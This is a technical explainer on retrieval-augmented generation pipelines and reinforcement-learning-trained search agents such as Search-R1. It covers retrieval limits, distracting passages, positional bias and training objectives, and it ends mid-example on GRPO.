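# Retrieval-augmented generation pipelines and search agents trained with reinforcement learning: how each works, generalises and fails

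## Two ways to connect a language model to a search engine

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches text from outside a language model and gives it to the model before it answers. A designer usually fixes the fetching steps in advance. Since 2025, researchers have also used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to teach open models to control the search themselves. These models write their own queries and keep searching until they can answer.

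Language models need outside text because the facts they store are fixed when training ends. Training stores those facts by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the stored knowledge can be incomplete, incorrect or out of date, and it doesn't include a client's files or yesterday's news. Further training can add missing material, but it costs more as the material grows, can damage the model's existing abilities, and requires access to the weights, which many commercial models do not offer.

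Language models are particularly weak on obscure facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested ten models of that period on questions about subjects of varying fame, measured by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least known subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored about 15% and OpenAI's far larger GPT-3 scored 19%, so the extra size helped very little. A model with 2.7 billion parameters, given one retrieved paragraph per question, beat GPT-3 on the same questions. But on questions about famous subjects, a misleading retrieved paragraph sometimes led a large model to answer incorrectly when it would have been right without retrieval.

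### The parts of a search system

The corpus is the collection of documents that a system can search. It may be a frozen copy of Wikipedia, a company's files, the live web, or a specialist library such as the 16 million biomedical abstracts that *PaperSearchQA* (2026) indexed. Designers usually cut long documents into passages short enough for a model to read several at once. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21 million passages of 100 words each.

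The retriever takes a query and returns the passages that rank highest for it. Some retrievers rank passages by the words they share with the query, and BM25 is the standard formula for this. It handles rare names and identifiers well but misses paraphrases. A dense retriever converts the query *x* and each passage *z* into vectors, **q**(*x*) and **d**(*z*), and ranks passages by the inner product **d**(*z*)·**q**(*x*). It is trained to place related texts near each other, so a passage can rank highly without sharing a word with the query. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it writes: the instructions, the question and any retrieved passages.

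A retriever works only from the query it receives, so a question like "Where did the author of *The Dispossessed* take a first degree?" may need two searches. The first might return a passage about the novel that names Ursula K. Le Guin as the author but doesn't mention her education. A second search, on Le Guin, might then return a passage about her life that includes her degree from Radcliffe College. Writing that second query requires knowing her name, which the original question doesn't give.

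This is a multi-hop question, which means that answering it takes facts from two or more documents. A single-hop question takes only one document. Le Guin is the bridge entity, the person or thing that links one document to the next. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the term with a question about when Radiohead's singer and songwriter was born, where the bridge entity is Thom Yorke.

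### Three designs

Tang and colleagues sort search systems by who decides the control flow, meaning the order and number of steps. In a retrieval pipeline (or RAG pipeline), the designer decides it before any question arrives. The simplest version uses the question as the query, searches once, places the best passages in the prompt and has the model write an answer. More elaborate pipelines rewrite the query, re-rank the passages or search in several rounds, but the designer still sets the schedule in advance.

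Given the question about *The Dispossessed*, the one-search pipeline fetches the passage on the novel and stops. The model now has the author's name but no evidence about her degree. It may abstain (decline to answer because the evidence is insufficient), guess, or answer from memory, using what is stored in its weights instead of retrieved text. A model with Le Guin's biography in its weights will produce "Radcliffe College" even though the search failed, so a correct answer is weak evidence of a good search. In 2020, Lewis and colleagues reported that when no retrieved passage contained the answer to a question typed into Google, their system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time.

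A prompted search loop searches several times, using a model that has been told how to take part but not trained for the task. An early example is IRCoT, introduced in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022). The software first searches on the question. The model reads the results and writes one sentence of reasoning. The software uses that sentence as the next query and adds the new paragraphs to those already in the prompt. The loop ends when the model writes "answer is:" or after eight steps, and the model then writes its final answer from everything collected.

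With IRCoT, the passage on *The Dispossessed* would lead the model to write that Ursula K. Le Guin wrote the novel. That sentence, used as a query, would retrieve her biography, and the next sentence could name Radcliffe College and end the loop. The model supplies the queries and can end the search, but the designer requires a search after every sentence and limits the number of steps. For this reason, Tang and colleagues class IRCoT as a fixed workflow. They class Search-o1, a system from January 2025 that is also prompted, as an agent because its model searches only when its reasoning requires it.

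Reinforcement learning trains a search agent both to search and to answer, and the model uses a search engine during training. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) or action. A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, including the reasoning, searches, returned passages and answer. The reward is a number that scores the attempt. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, while a process reward scores intermediate steps such as single searches. Training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in high-scoring rollouts.

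*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how little the designer needs to specify. The model writes a query between two markers. The software then pauses the model, retrieves three passages, inserts them into the text and lets the model continue. The rollout ends when the model writes an answer between another pair of markers or uses up its search budget, the maximum number of searches allowed per question. The reward depends only on whether the answer matches the reference answer, and nobody labels individual queries as good or bad.

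In one possible rollout on the question about *The Dispossessed*, the model searches for the novel, then for Le Guin's education, answers "Radcliffe College" and earns a reward of 1. In another, it stops after the passage on the novel, guesses "Columbia University" and earns 0. Training on this pair favours the extra search. But a rollout in which the model never searches and recalls "Radcliffe College" from memory earns the same reward as the rollout with two good searches. A rise in a trained agent's score therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better searching.

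The trained model decides what to search for, how often to search and when to stop, within the budget. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that training can also shape how the model works the retrieved text into its reasoning. The designer now influences these decisions through the reward and the choice of training questions. When answering a question, a trained agent may differ from a prompted loop only in its weights, since Search-R1 also starts from a short written instruction and the same software could run an untrained model. *Agentic Search* (2026), a tutorial at CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management, also distinguishes "prompting only" from systems in which the "agent learns to search".

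### A short history

Lewis and colleagues introduced the term RAG in 2020 for a system in which they trained the query encoder and the answering model together, whereas a typical pipeline now leaves the language model frozen. They also showed that replacing the document index updates the system's knowledge. A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser by imitating some 6,000 human demonstrations. They also tried reinforcement learning, but their best version instead generated 64 answers per question and kept the one scored highest by a separate model trained on human preferences. Later systems, from ReAct and IRCoT in 2022 to Search-o1 in January 2025, prompted a language model to search in a loop. Search-R1, *ReSearch* (2025) and *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) followed in March 2025, and all three learned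 to search by reinforcement learning without worked examples to imitate. *PaperSearchQA* credits Search-R1 and R1-Searcher as the first open question-answering agents of this type, but adds that OpenAI's closed systems o3 and Deep Research "likely explored this earlier".

The distinction between prompted loops and trained agents has since become less clear. Developers now routinely train general-purpose models with reinforcement learning, often with tools, so a model that is only prompted to search may already have practised searching extensively during training. The distinction is clearer in the 2025 experiments on small open models. Jin and colleagues, for instance, compared prompting with search training within the same model family, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. With newer models, comparing a prompted model with a trained one means little without knowing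 what training the prompted model had already received.

### The usual tests

Jin and colleagues tested Search-R1 on seven public question sets that recur throughout research on search agents. Three consist mainly of single-hop questions. Natural Questions (NQ) contains queries that people typed into Google, with answers that annotators marked on Wikipedia pages. *TriviaQA* contains 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), who compiled it, describe the questions as relatively complex, but Yang and colleagues object that most can be answered from a few neighbouring sentences in one paragraph. PopQA, introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, contains 14,000 questions generated by template from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It deliberately includes subjects that few people look up.

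The other four are multi-hop. For HotpotQA, crowd workers read pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote 113,000 questions that were meant to require both. In a sample of 100 questions, 42% required the reader to identify a bridge entity before taking the next step. Others asked for a comparison, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant had played for more NBA teams. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) describes 2WikiMultiHopQA, which uses templates and logical rules to combine Wikipedia text with Wikidata. One rule turns "father of the father" into "paternal grandfather", and *ConRAG* (2026) points out that the new wording doesn't mention the person in between.

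In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) argued that models could solve most existing multi-hop question sets through shortcuts, without connecting the facts. They therefore built about 25,000 questions of two to four hops by chaining single-hop questions, and kept a chain only if each question after the first depended on the answer to the one before. A model limited to single-hop reasoning scored 30 points lower on MuSiQue than on the older sets. Some of the chained questions are awkwardly worded, and *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (2023) excludes those with three or four hops, many of which people find hard to understand.

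Bamboogle is much smaller, with 125 handwritten two-hop questions. It includes only questions whose evidence is on Wikipedia but which, as *OptiSet* (2026) explains, a direct web search often fails to answer correctly. A single question changes the score by 0.8 percentage points, and a score of 40% has a standard error of more than 4 points, so small differences on Bamboogle deserve little weight.

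The most common score on all seven sets is exact match (EM), the share of answers that equal a reference answer as text after simple normalisation. *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier reading-comprehension test, ignored punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and accepted a match with any of several reference answers. Exact match is easy to compute and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but it is strict, so "Radcliffe" scores zero if the reference is "Radcliffe College". On SQuAD, one person's answers exactly matched other people's only 77.0% of the time, and most of the mismatches came from inessential extra words. Some researchers use looser rules. Song and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference anywhere, and separately asked another language model to judge it, so their percentages are not comparable with exact-match scores.

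Whether a test shows generalisation depends on the training questions. A question set is in-domain for an agent if the agent's developers took training questions from it, even though the test questions are different, and out-of-domain if they took none. The same set can be in-domain for one agent and out-of-domain for another, as 2WikiMultiHopQA is here.

| Question set | Hops | Search-R1 | R1-Searcher |
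|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | mostly one | in-domain | not tested |
| TriviaQA | mostly one | out-of-domain | not tested |
| PopQA | one | out-of-domain | not tested |
| HotpotQA | mostly two | in-domain | in-domain |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | two or more | out-of-domain | in-domain |
| MuSiQue | two to four | out-of-domain | out-of-domain |
| Bamboogle | two | out-of-domain | out-of-domain |

In the main Search-R1 tests, "out-of-domain" means only that the questions were new to the agent. Every question set used the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia and dense retriever that the agent had trained with, and each search returned three passages. Song and colleagues went further with Bamboogle by also testing their agent on it with live Google results.

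## How a retrieval pipeline builds its prompt, and where it fails

A retrieval pipeline splits the documents into passages and indexes them before any question arrives, then runs the remaining steps for each question. Each step works only on what the previous step passed along, so later steps rarely recover evidence that an earlier step dropped.

### Splitting and indexing

The simplest way to split a document is to cut it into passages, or chunks, of a fixed number of tokens, with a small overlap between neighbours. Tang and colleagues point out that these cuts can fall in the middle of a thought. Suppose a cut separates a sentence that introduces Ursula K. Le Guin from one that begins "She took her degree at Radcliffe College". The second passage may then lack her name, and a search for Le Guin may miss it. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering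 a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* that very short passages leave some questions unanswerable, while very long ones bring noise into the answers.

Some designers have a language model split each document where the topic changes. Others use late chunking, which runs the whole document through the embedding model (the model that turns text into vectors) before dividing it. The vector for the Radcliffe passage can then reflect Le Guin's name even though the passage contains only "she". Both methods take extra computation for every document.

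Indexing stores each passage in a form that the retriever can search. BM25 uses a record of which words occur in which passages, while dense retrieval uses one vector per passage, stored beside the original text. That vector represents everything in the passage, so one clause about a degree may barely affect the vector of a passage that is mostly about novels. Another difficulty is that users ask questions but passages are written as statements. The Doc2query method narrows this gap by adding machine-written questions to each document before indexing.

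### Forming the query and ranking passages

Searching with the user's own words fails in a conversation, where a message like "Explain this concept further" gives the retriever nothing to match. Barnett and colleagues built a tutoring system for university students in which a language model used the earlier conversation to rewrite such messages before retrieval. But a rewrite can drop or change one of the user's conditions, and the retriever cannot detect this.

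The retriever then returns the *k* passages with the highest scores. A dense retriever computes each score as the inner product **d**(*z*)·**q**(*x*), multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no simple individual meaning. The invented example below uses vectors of only three numbers, which stand for the novel *The Dispossessed*, university education and Le Guin's life.

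The question "Where did the author of *The Dispossessed* take a first degree?" gets the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). The last number is zero because the question doesn't name Le Guin. The query "Ursula K. Le Guin education" gets (0, 0.6, 0.8).

| Passage | Vector | Score for the question | Score for the Le Guin query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching *The Dispossessed* at universities | (0.7, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.98 | 0.50 |
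| The novel's plot and author | (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| What a first degree is | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Le Guin's education | (0.1, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.44 | 1.00 |

If *k* is 3, a search on the question returns the first three passages and leaves out the one with the answer. The top result is about both the novel and universities, but it doesn't help. The Le Guin query would rank the right passage first, but writing it requires the name, which the first search has yet to supply. A single query built from a two-hop question therefore tends to miss the second document, which often names the bridge entity without repeating the question's terms. BM25 has the same problem because Le Guin's biography may share little more than the word "degree" with the question. A dense retriever sometimes succeeds if its training placed an author's name close to the titles of her books.

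Researchers measure this loss with recall@*k*, the share of the needed passages among the top *k*. In the example, recall@3 is one half. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that leaving needed evidence below the cut-off limits the answer however well the model reasons. Raising *k* to 4 would solve the problem in this tiny corpus, but in a corpus the size of Wikipedia, many texts about novels or degrees could outrank Le Guin's biography.

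Many pipelines run BM25 and a dense retriever side by side and merge their rankings, so that they can match both rare names and paraphrases. This doesn't help here, because the query sent to both retrievers doesn't include Le Guin's name.

### Reranking, assembling the prompt and answering

A reranker reorders perhaps 20 or 25 retrieved passages. It reads the query and each passage together, so it can judge the match more precisely than a comparison of two separately computed vectors can. It is too slow to run on a whole corpus, and it can't restore a passage that the retriever left out.

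How much reranking helps depends on the retriever. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B the top five passages for questions from NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA. Reranking the first 25 results raised accuracy from 51.2% to 59.3% with BM25 as the retriever, but only from 68.0% to 68.5% with a dense retriever.

The pipeline then combines the instructions, the remaining passages and the question into a prompt. If the passages don't all fit, it has to drop or shorten some, which can remove the answer. Barnett and colleagues found that including file names and passage numbers in the prompt made it easier for the model to extract the required information. The model then writes its answer, which may be wrong even when the prompt contains all the necessary information.

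Barnett and colleagues list seven ways in which a pipeline can fail.

| Failure point | Where it occurs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content | Corpus | No document contains the answer, but the system may answer anyway |
| Missed top-ranked documents | Retrieval | The document with the answer ranks below the cut-off |
| Not in context | Prompt assembly | The system retrieves the document but leaves it out of the prompt |
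| Not extracted | Generation | The model overlooks the answer among noise or contradictions |
| Wrong format | Generation | The model ignores a request for, say, a table |
| Incorrect specificity | Generation | The answer is too general or too detailed for the user |
| Incomplete | Generation | The answer omits information that the prompt contained |

The list comes from three systems: a tool for reading research papers, the student tutor, and a test in which GPT-4 answered 1,000 biomedical questions from retrieved papers. In the biomedical test, the researchers, who were not biomedical experts, checked by hand every answer that an automatic grader had marked wrong. They don't report how often each failure occurred, so engineers can use the list as a checklist but not to decide which failure to fix first. Controlled experiments have measured some of these failures.

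### The limits of single-vector retrieval

Even a well-written query can fail if the vectors are too small to express every combination of documents that users might want. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a version of this claim. Take *n* documents, each represented by a vector of length 1 with *d* numbers. Suppose that for every possible set of *k* documents there is some query that ranks exactly those *k* at the top, with a gap of at least 2γ between the lowest score inside the set and the highest score outside it. Then, with C(n, k) for the number of such sets,

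C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ).

The proof compares volumes. Each set needs its own query vector, and the score gap means that any two of these vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around them therefore don't overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. This limits the number of small balls, and the limit grows with the dimension *d*.

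For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 12 dimensions to retrieve every possible pair, 425 for every set of 100 and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Weller and colleagues say that most embeddings for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and that the largest in research have about 4,096. So the bound seriously limits retrieval for queries with many relevant documents, but hardly affects a two-hop question that needs only two.

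The bound is also far too optimistic. Weller and colleagues tried to reach it by adjusting the vectors directly on the test data, without requiring them to represent language. They needed more than 18 dimensions to retrieve every pair among 100 documents, whereas the formula gives 4. They extrapolate from small experiments to estimate that 1,024 dimensions could handle every pair among about 4 million documents. That is fewer than the 21 million passages in Lewis and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia, although real users will ask for only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs.

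To test actual embedding models, Weller and colleagues created LIMIT, a dataset of simple questions. Its 50,000 documents list things that invented people like, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. The right answer is always two people. Leading embedding models struggled to reach a recall@100 of 20%. On a small version with just 46 documents, the best model ranked less than 60% of the right documents in the top two.

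The theorem alone doesn't explain these results, because the directly adjusted vectors solved the small version with 12 dimensions and the embedding models had 1,024 or more. The models must also be using their dimensions poorly. Training one model on similar examples raised its recall@10 only from near zero to 2.8%, so unfamiliar subject matter doesn't explain the failure either.

BM25 scored almost perfectly on LIMIT because the queries and documents used the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced words in the small version's documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while the Qwen3 embedding model's score fell by 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the queries and documents together, answered every query correctly when given all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt. This supports using a reranker, provided the first search has found the right documents.

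### Distracting passages

A distracting passage looks relevant but doesn't contain the answer, like the passage about teaching *The Dispossessed* at universities. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how strongly such a passage misleads a model. They show the model the question *q* and the irrelevant passage *p*, and tell it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain an answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

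DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

They call a passage a hard distractor if this value is above 0.8 and a weak one if it is below 0.2. For questions from NQ, they placed a single distractor next to the correct passage. A hard distractor lowered the accuracy of seven models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, by about 6 to 11 points. Even the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 81.1% with the correct passage alone to 80.1% with a weak distractor added and to 75.2% with a hard one.

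In one example, the question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*, while the distractor says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

Better retrievers find more of these distracting passages, as well as more correct ones. Amiraz and colleagues found that reranking made the irrelevant passages near the top more distracting on average. A plausible reason is that an irrelevant passage has to look very convincing to get past both the retriever and the reranker. In tests by Cuconasu and colleagues, dense retrieval returned at least one hard distractor in its top ten results for more than 60% of questions. Dense retrieval still led to much better answers than BM25, so the distractors only partly offset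 its advantage.

Adding distractors also makes the prompt longer, which can itself hurt accuracy. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of the distractors' content by replacing distractors without changing the number of passages. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 52.5% exact match with only the correct passage and 24.5% with 19 highly ranked passages that lacked the answer added. Replacing 15 of the 19 with passages from far down the ranking raised the score only to 30.5%. Similarity to the question therefore accounts for some of the loss, but most of it remained while the prompt was still long and contained four highly ranked distractors.

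A few hard distractors may do most of the harm. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept prompts at a fixed length of up to 128,000 tokens and varied only the share of hard distractors, passages that BM25 retrieved for the question but that didn't contain the answer. The rest was either random Wikipedia text or repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky. For Qwen2.5-7B on NQ, with the repeated sentences as filler, the first 10% of hard distractors caused 58% of the total harm, compared with the 10% expected if every distractor did equal harm.

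Gao and colleagues explain this with attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1, so text that attracts more attention leaves less for the rest. If *p* is the share of hard distractors, the attention left for the correct passage is

A(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c).

Here *a* is the pull of the distractor text if all of it were easy to ignore, *b* is its pull if all of it were hard to ignore, and *c* is the pull of the instructions and the question. Because *b* is much larger than *a*, the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. The researchers measured the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that locate relevant text and estimated that a hard distractor token receives about 340 times as much attention as an easy filler token. If hard distractors made up 10% of the distractor text, they would receive about 97% of the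 attention that goes to distractors.

This makes it hard to repair a long prompt by filtering. Gao and colleagues cut prompts from 131,000 tokens to 47,000 by removing either hard distractors or random passages, and accuracy improved by nearly the same amount either way. Removing hard distractors was clearly better only in the shortest prompts, where almost no hard distractors were left. Most of the benefit therefore came from shortening the prompt. A pipeline that passes on five short passages stays far below these lengths, but a system that keeps the results of many searches can reach them.

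Training can make a model less sensitive to irrelevant text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, says that irrelevant documents lowered the model's factual scores by 30% to 40% compared with its scores without documents. Further training on questions with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%.

### Where the evidence stands in the prompt

The order of the passages can matter too. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave several models 2,655 questions from NQ, each with 20 passages. One passage contained the answer, and the other 19 did not, though a dense retriever had ranked them highly. The researchers then moved the correct passage to different places in the prompt.

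GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the right passage came first of 20, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. It scored 56.1% with no passages, so supplying 20 with the answer in the middle was slightly worse than supplying none. With only the correct passage, it scored 88.3%. The effect of position varied by model, and Anthropic's Claude-1.3 scored between 55.9% and 60.1% wherever the correct passage was placed.

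Newer models show much less of this effect in prompts of similar size. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with 20 documents and 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B. The gap was often larger in other languages. Part of the apparent progress since 2023 may come from an easier test, because Li and colleagues filled the prompts with randomly chosen documents, which are easier to ignore than the highly ranked ones Liu and colleagues used.

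Longer prompts still cause problems for some recent models, depending on what fills them. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested five models on reasoning tasks in prompts of 64,000 tokens. With one type of filler, accuracy was 22 to 94 points lower when the task was in the middle rather than at the end. With neutral filler, most of the models showed almost no difference. Of the wrong answers for tasks in the middle, 76% matched the answer to another question in the filler, which suggests the models often solved the wrong problem. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted facts reliably from every part of a long text, while Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped to nearly 50% on questions that required an inference from the middle.

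In an ordinary pipeline, reordering the retrieved passages seems to improve results little. Cuconasu and colleagues measured which positions each model used best, then put the highest-ranked passages there. Given five passages from dense retrieval and reranking, Llama-3.3-70B scored 74.3% with this order and 74.6% with a random one. They suggest that the effects cancel out because correct passages and hard distractors both tend to rank highly, and a favoured position increases the influence of either. For short prompts, designers can therefore gain more by improving the passages than by reordering them.

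### Repairs that need no training

Several methods improve the search without changing the model's weights. The simplest is query rewriting, in which a language model turns the question into better search text. In a variant called HyDE, the model writes a hypothetical answer, which becomes the search text, because a passage usually resembles an answer more than a question. For the question about *The Dispossessed*, the model might write "Ursula K. Le Guin took her first degree at Columbia University". The college is wrong, but the sentence contains her name and could retrieve her biography. If the model names the wrong author, the retriever will return passages about that person. HyDE can therefore connect the two documents only when the model can already supply the link between them.

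Decomposition splits the question into parts, such as "Who wrote *The Dispossessed*?" and "Where did that person take a first degree?" The software searches on the first part, has the model extract the author's name from the results, and inserts it into the second part before searching again. The model no longer needs to know the author beforehand, but it must recognise that the question has two parts and split it correctly. If the first answer is wrong, the second search will be about the wrong person.

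In a prompted search loop, the model can choose each step as it goes instead of planning them all at the start. In ReAct, the model alternates between writing a thought and choosing an action, and the software returns the result of each action. In the Wikipedia version, a few worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to open a page by name, look for a phrase on that page or finish with an answer. If the page on *The Dispossessed* names Le Guin, the model can open her page next, and if a page doesn't exist, it can try another title. Decomposing a question into a fixed list of sub-questions doesn't allow this kind of correction.

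IRCoT uses each sentence of reasoning as the next query, so the model doesn't have to decide when to search or how to phrase a query. But the results then depend on how well that sentence works as a query, and a vague one like "The author probably studied in the United States" is unlikely to find Le Guin's biography.

Search-o1 lets the model decide when to search and has it condense the retrieved documents in a separate step before they enter its reasoning. This keeps out much of the distracting material, but the summary can also omit the fact the model needed. Search-o1 depends on the model already being capable. *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists it as using QwQ-32B-preview, which Alibaba had previously trained for long reasoning.

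All these methods depend on skills that the model already has. A prompt can allow searching and specify the format, but the model still has to identify which fact is missing, write a query that the retriever can match, and recognise whether a result answers it. Tang and colleagues note that models judge the limits of their own knowledge poorly, so a model that decides when to search may skip a search that it needs. Each additional search also adds text that may contain distractors. Prompting can't correct a model that regularly makes these decisions badly, which is the main reason to train the model to make them.

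### What fixed steps make easier

Because a pipeline runs the same steps each time, an engineer can save the output of each step and trace a wrong answer to its source. For the failed question about *The Dispossessed*, the engineer can check whether Le Guin's biography is in the corpus, whether it was among the 25 retrieved passages, whether the reranker kept it and whether it reached the prompt. Tang and colleagues point out that a score based only on correct answers doesn't show whether the model ignored the evidence or the retriever never found it.

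Engineers can also test the parts separately. They can measure a retriever's recall@*k* without running a language model, or keep the passages fixed and compare several language models on them. They still need to test the whole system, since a better reranker can also deliver more distracting passages. Barnett and colleagues consider full validation possible only once the system is in use, because suitable test questions for a particular application often don't exist before launch.

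To update the system's knowledge, an engineer only has to change the documents in the index. The pipeline can also restrict which passages each user may retrieve. Restricting access is much harder once a model has been trained on the documents. Replacing the embedding model is more work because vectors from different models aren't comparable, so the engineer has to index every passage again.

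## How reinforcement learning trains a model to search

A developer improves a trained search agent by scoring its attempts, because the agent has no fixed steps that an engineer could repair one at a time. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes Search-R1, which is trained this way, as the most widely adopted of the baselines that reward only the answer.

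### The objective

Search-R1 looks for the weights θ that maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL[π_θ(y | x; R) ‖ π_ref(y | x; R)].

Here *x* is a training question, *y* is a rollout and *R* is the search engine. The reward r(x, y) is 1 if the rollout's answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over questions and rollouts. π_θ is the policy being trained, and π_ref is a fixed reference model. *R* appears in both π_θ and π_ref because a rollout includes search results as well as text the model wrote.

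The second term is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's by averaging log(π_θ/π_ref) over the trained model's rollouts. The penalty discourages the model from drifting into strange text that happens to earn rewards. Jin and colleagues kept it light by setting β to 0.001. Song and colleagues removed it when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, and the model occasionally wrote nonsense late in training.

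### One rollout, step by step

Search-R1 produces each rollout as follows:

1. The software gives the model the question and a short instruction, which requires it to reason whenever it receives new information.
2. The model writes until it completes a query, completes an answer or ends its text.
3. After a query, the software adds the top three passages between markers of their own, and the model continues.
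4. After an answer, the rollout ends.
5. If the model has produced neither, the software inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and lets it try again.
6. After four actions, the rollout ends even if there is no answer.

In the published algorithm, malformed attempts and the final answer both count toward the limit of four actions, so a model that uses all four on searches never answers and receives no reward.

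Jin and colleagues illustrate the process with a question about the birthplace of the singer behind Curious, a women's fragrance. A version of Qwen2.5-7B they trained without a search engine assumed the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston". The Search-R1 version searched for the fragrance, found Britney Spears's name, and searched for her birthplace, which is McComb, Mississippi. It then searched for McComb itself before giving the right answer. Jin and colleagues interpret this third search as self-verification, though the model would have received the same reward of 1 without it.

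Jin and colleagues trained their models on questions from NQ and HotpotQA for 500 steps, using one machine with eight graphics processors. For about the first 100 steps, the 7-billion-parameter base model (one without further training to follow instructions) gave shorter responses as it dropped filler words. After that it searched more often, its responses grew longer and its rewards rose. Average exact match over the seven question sets was 0.375 when each search returned one passage, 0.431 with three and 0.400 with five. They suggest that one passage often misses the evidence, while five bring in noise that can teach the model to disregard what it retrieves.

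### Why the loss leaves out retrieved text

The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and it normally covers every token in a rollout. Training makes those tokens more likely after a successful attempt and less likely after a failure. But many tokens in a search rollout come from Wikipedia. If the loss included them, training would also change how likely the model is to write the retrieved passages itself, which doesn't improve its queries or answers.

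Search-R1 therefore masks the retrieved text in the loss. It gives each token an indicator I, which is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the search engine supplied it, and computes the loss only where I = 1. The model still reads the passages, and its later tokens depend on them. In the fragrance example, the loss excludes the passage about Britney Spears's birth but includes the query that retrieved it and the answer that followed.

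Jin and colleagues tested the mask by training with and without it. For the Qwen2.5-7B base model, average exact match was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without, and the masked version was better on all seven question sets. For the 3B model, the averages were 0.303 and 0.262. The unmasked 3B version did slightly better on MuSiQue and Bamboogle, though the difference on Bamboogle was two questions. Masking has since become common practice. R1-Searcher uses it, and *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) uses it to train agents that can also receive images.

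### PPO and GRPO

Jin and colleagues used two algorithms to turn rewards into weight changes: Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), their default, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Both rely on the advantage, a number for how much better an attempt turned out than expected. For each token that the model wrote, both maximise

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A).

*A* is the advantage, and ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced the rollout. Training makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The clip limits this effect so that a few lucky rollouts can't change the model too much at once. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once the token is 1.2 times as likely as before, and lowering the probability of one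 with a negative advantage brings none once it is 0.8 times as likely.

PPO estimates the expected reward with a critic, a second model that learns to predict the final reward from the text so far. With Jin and colleagues' settings, and ignoring the KL penalty, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. Suppose the critic predicts 0.3 before the model searches for Le Guin's education and 0.8 after her biography arrives. If the rollout succeeds and earns a reward of 1, the query has an advantage of about 0.7 and the words the model writes after the biography have an advantage of about 0.2. PPO can give the search more credit than the words that follow it, provided the critic's predictions are accurate.

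GRPO has no critic. It runs several rollouts on the same question and compares their rewards:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Jin and colleagues used groups of five. This invented group attempts the question about where the author of *The Dispossessed* took a first degree:

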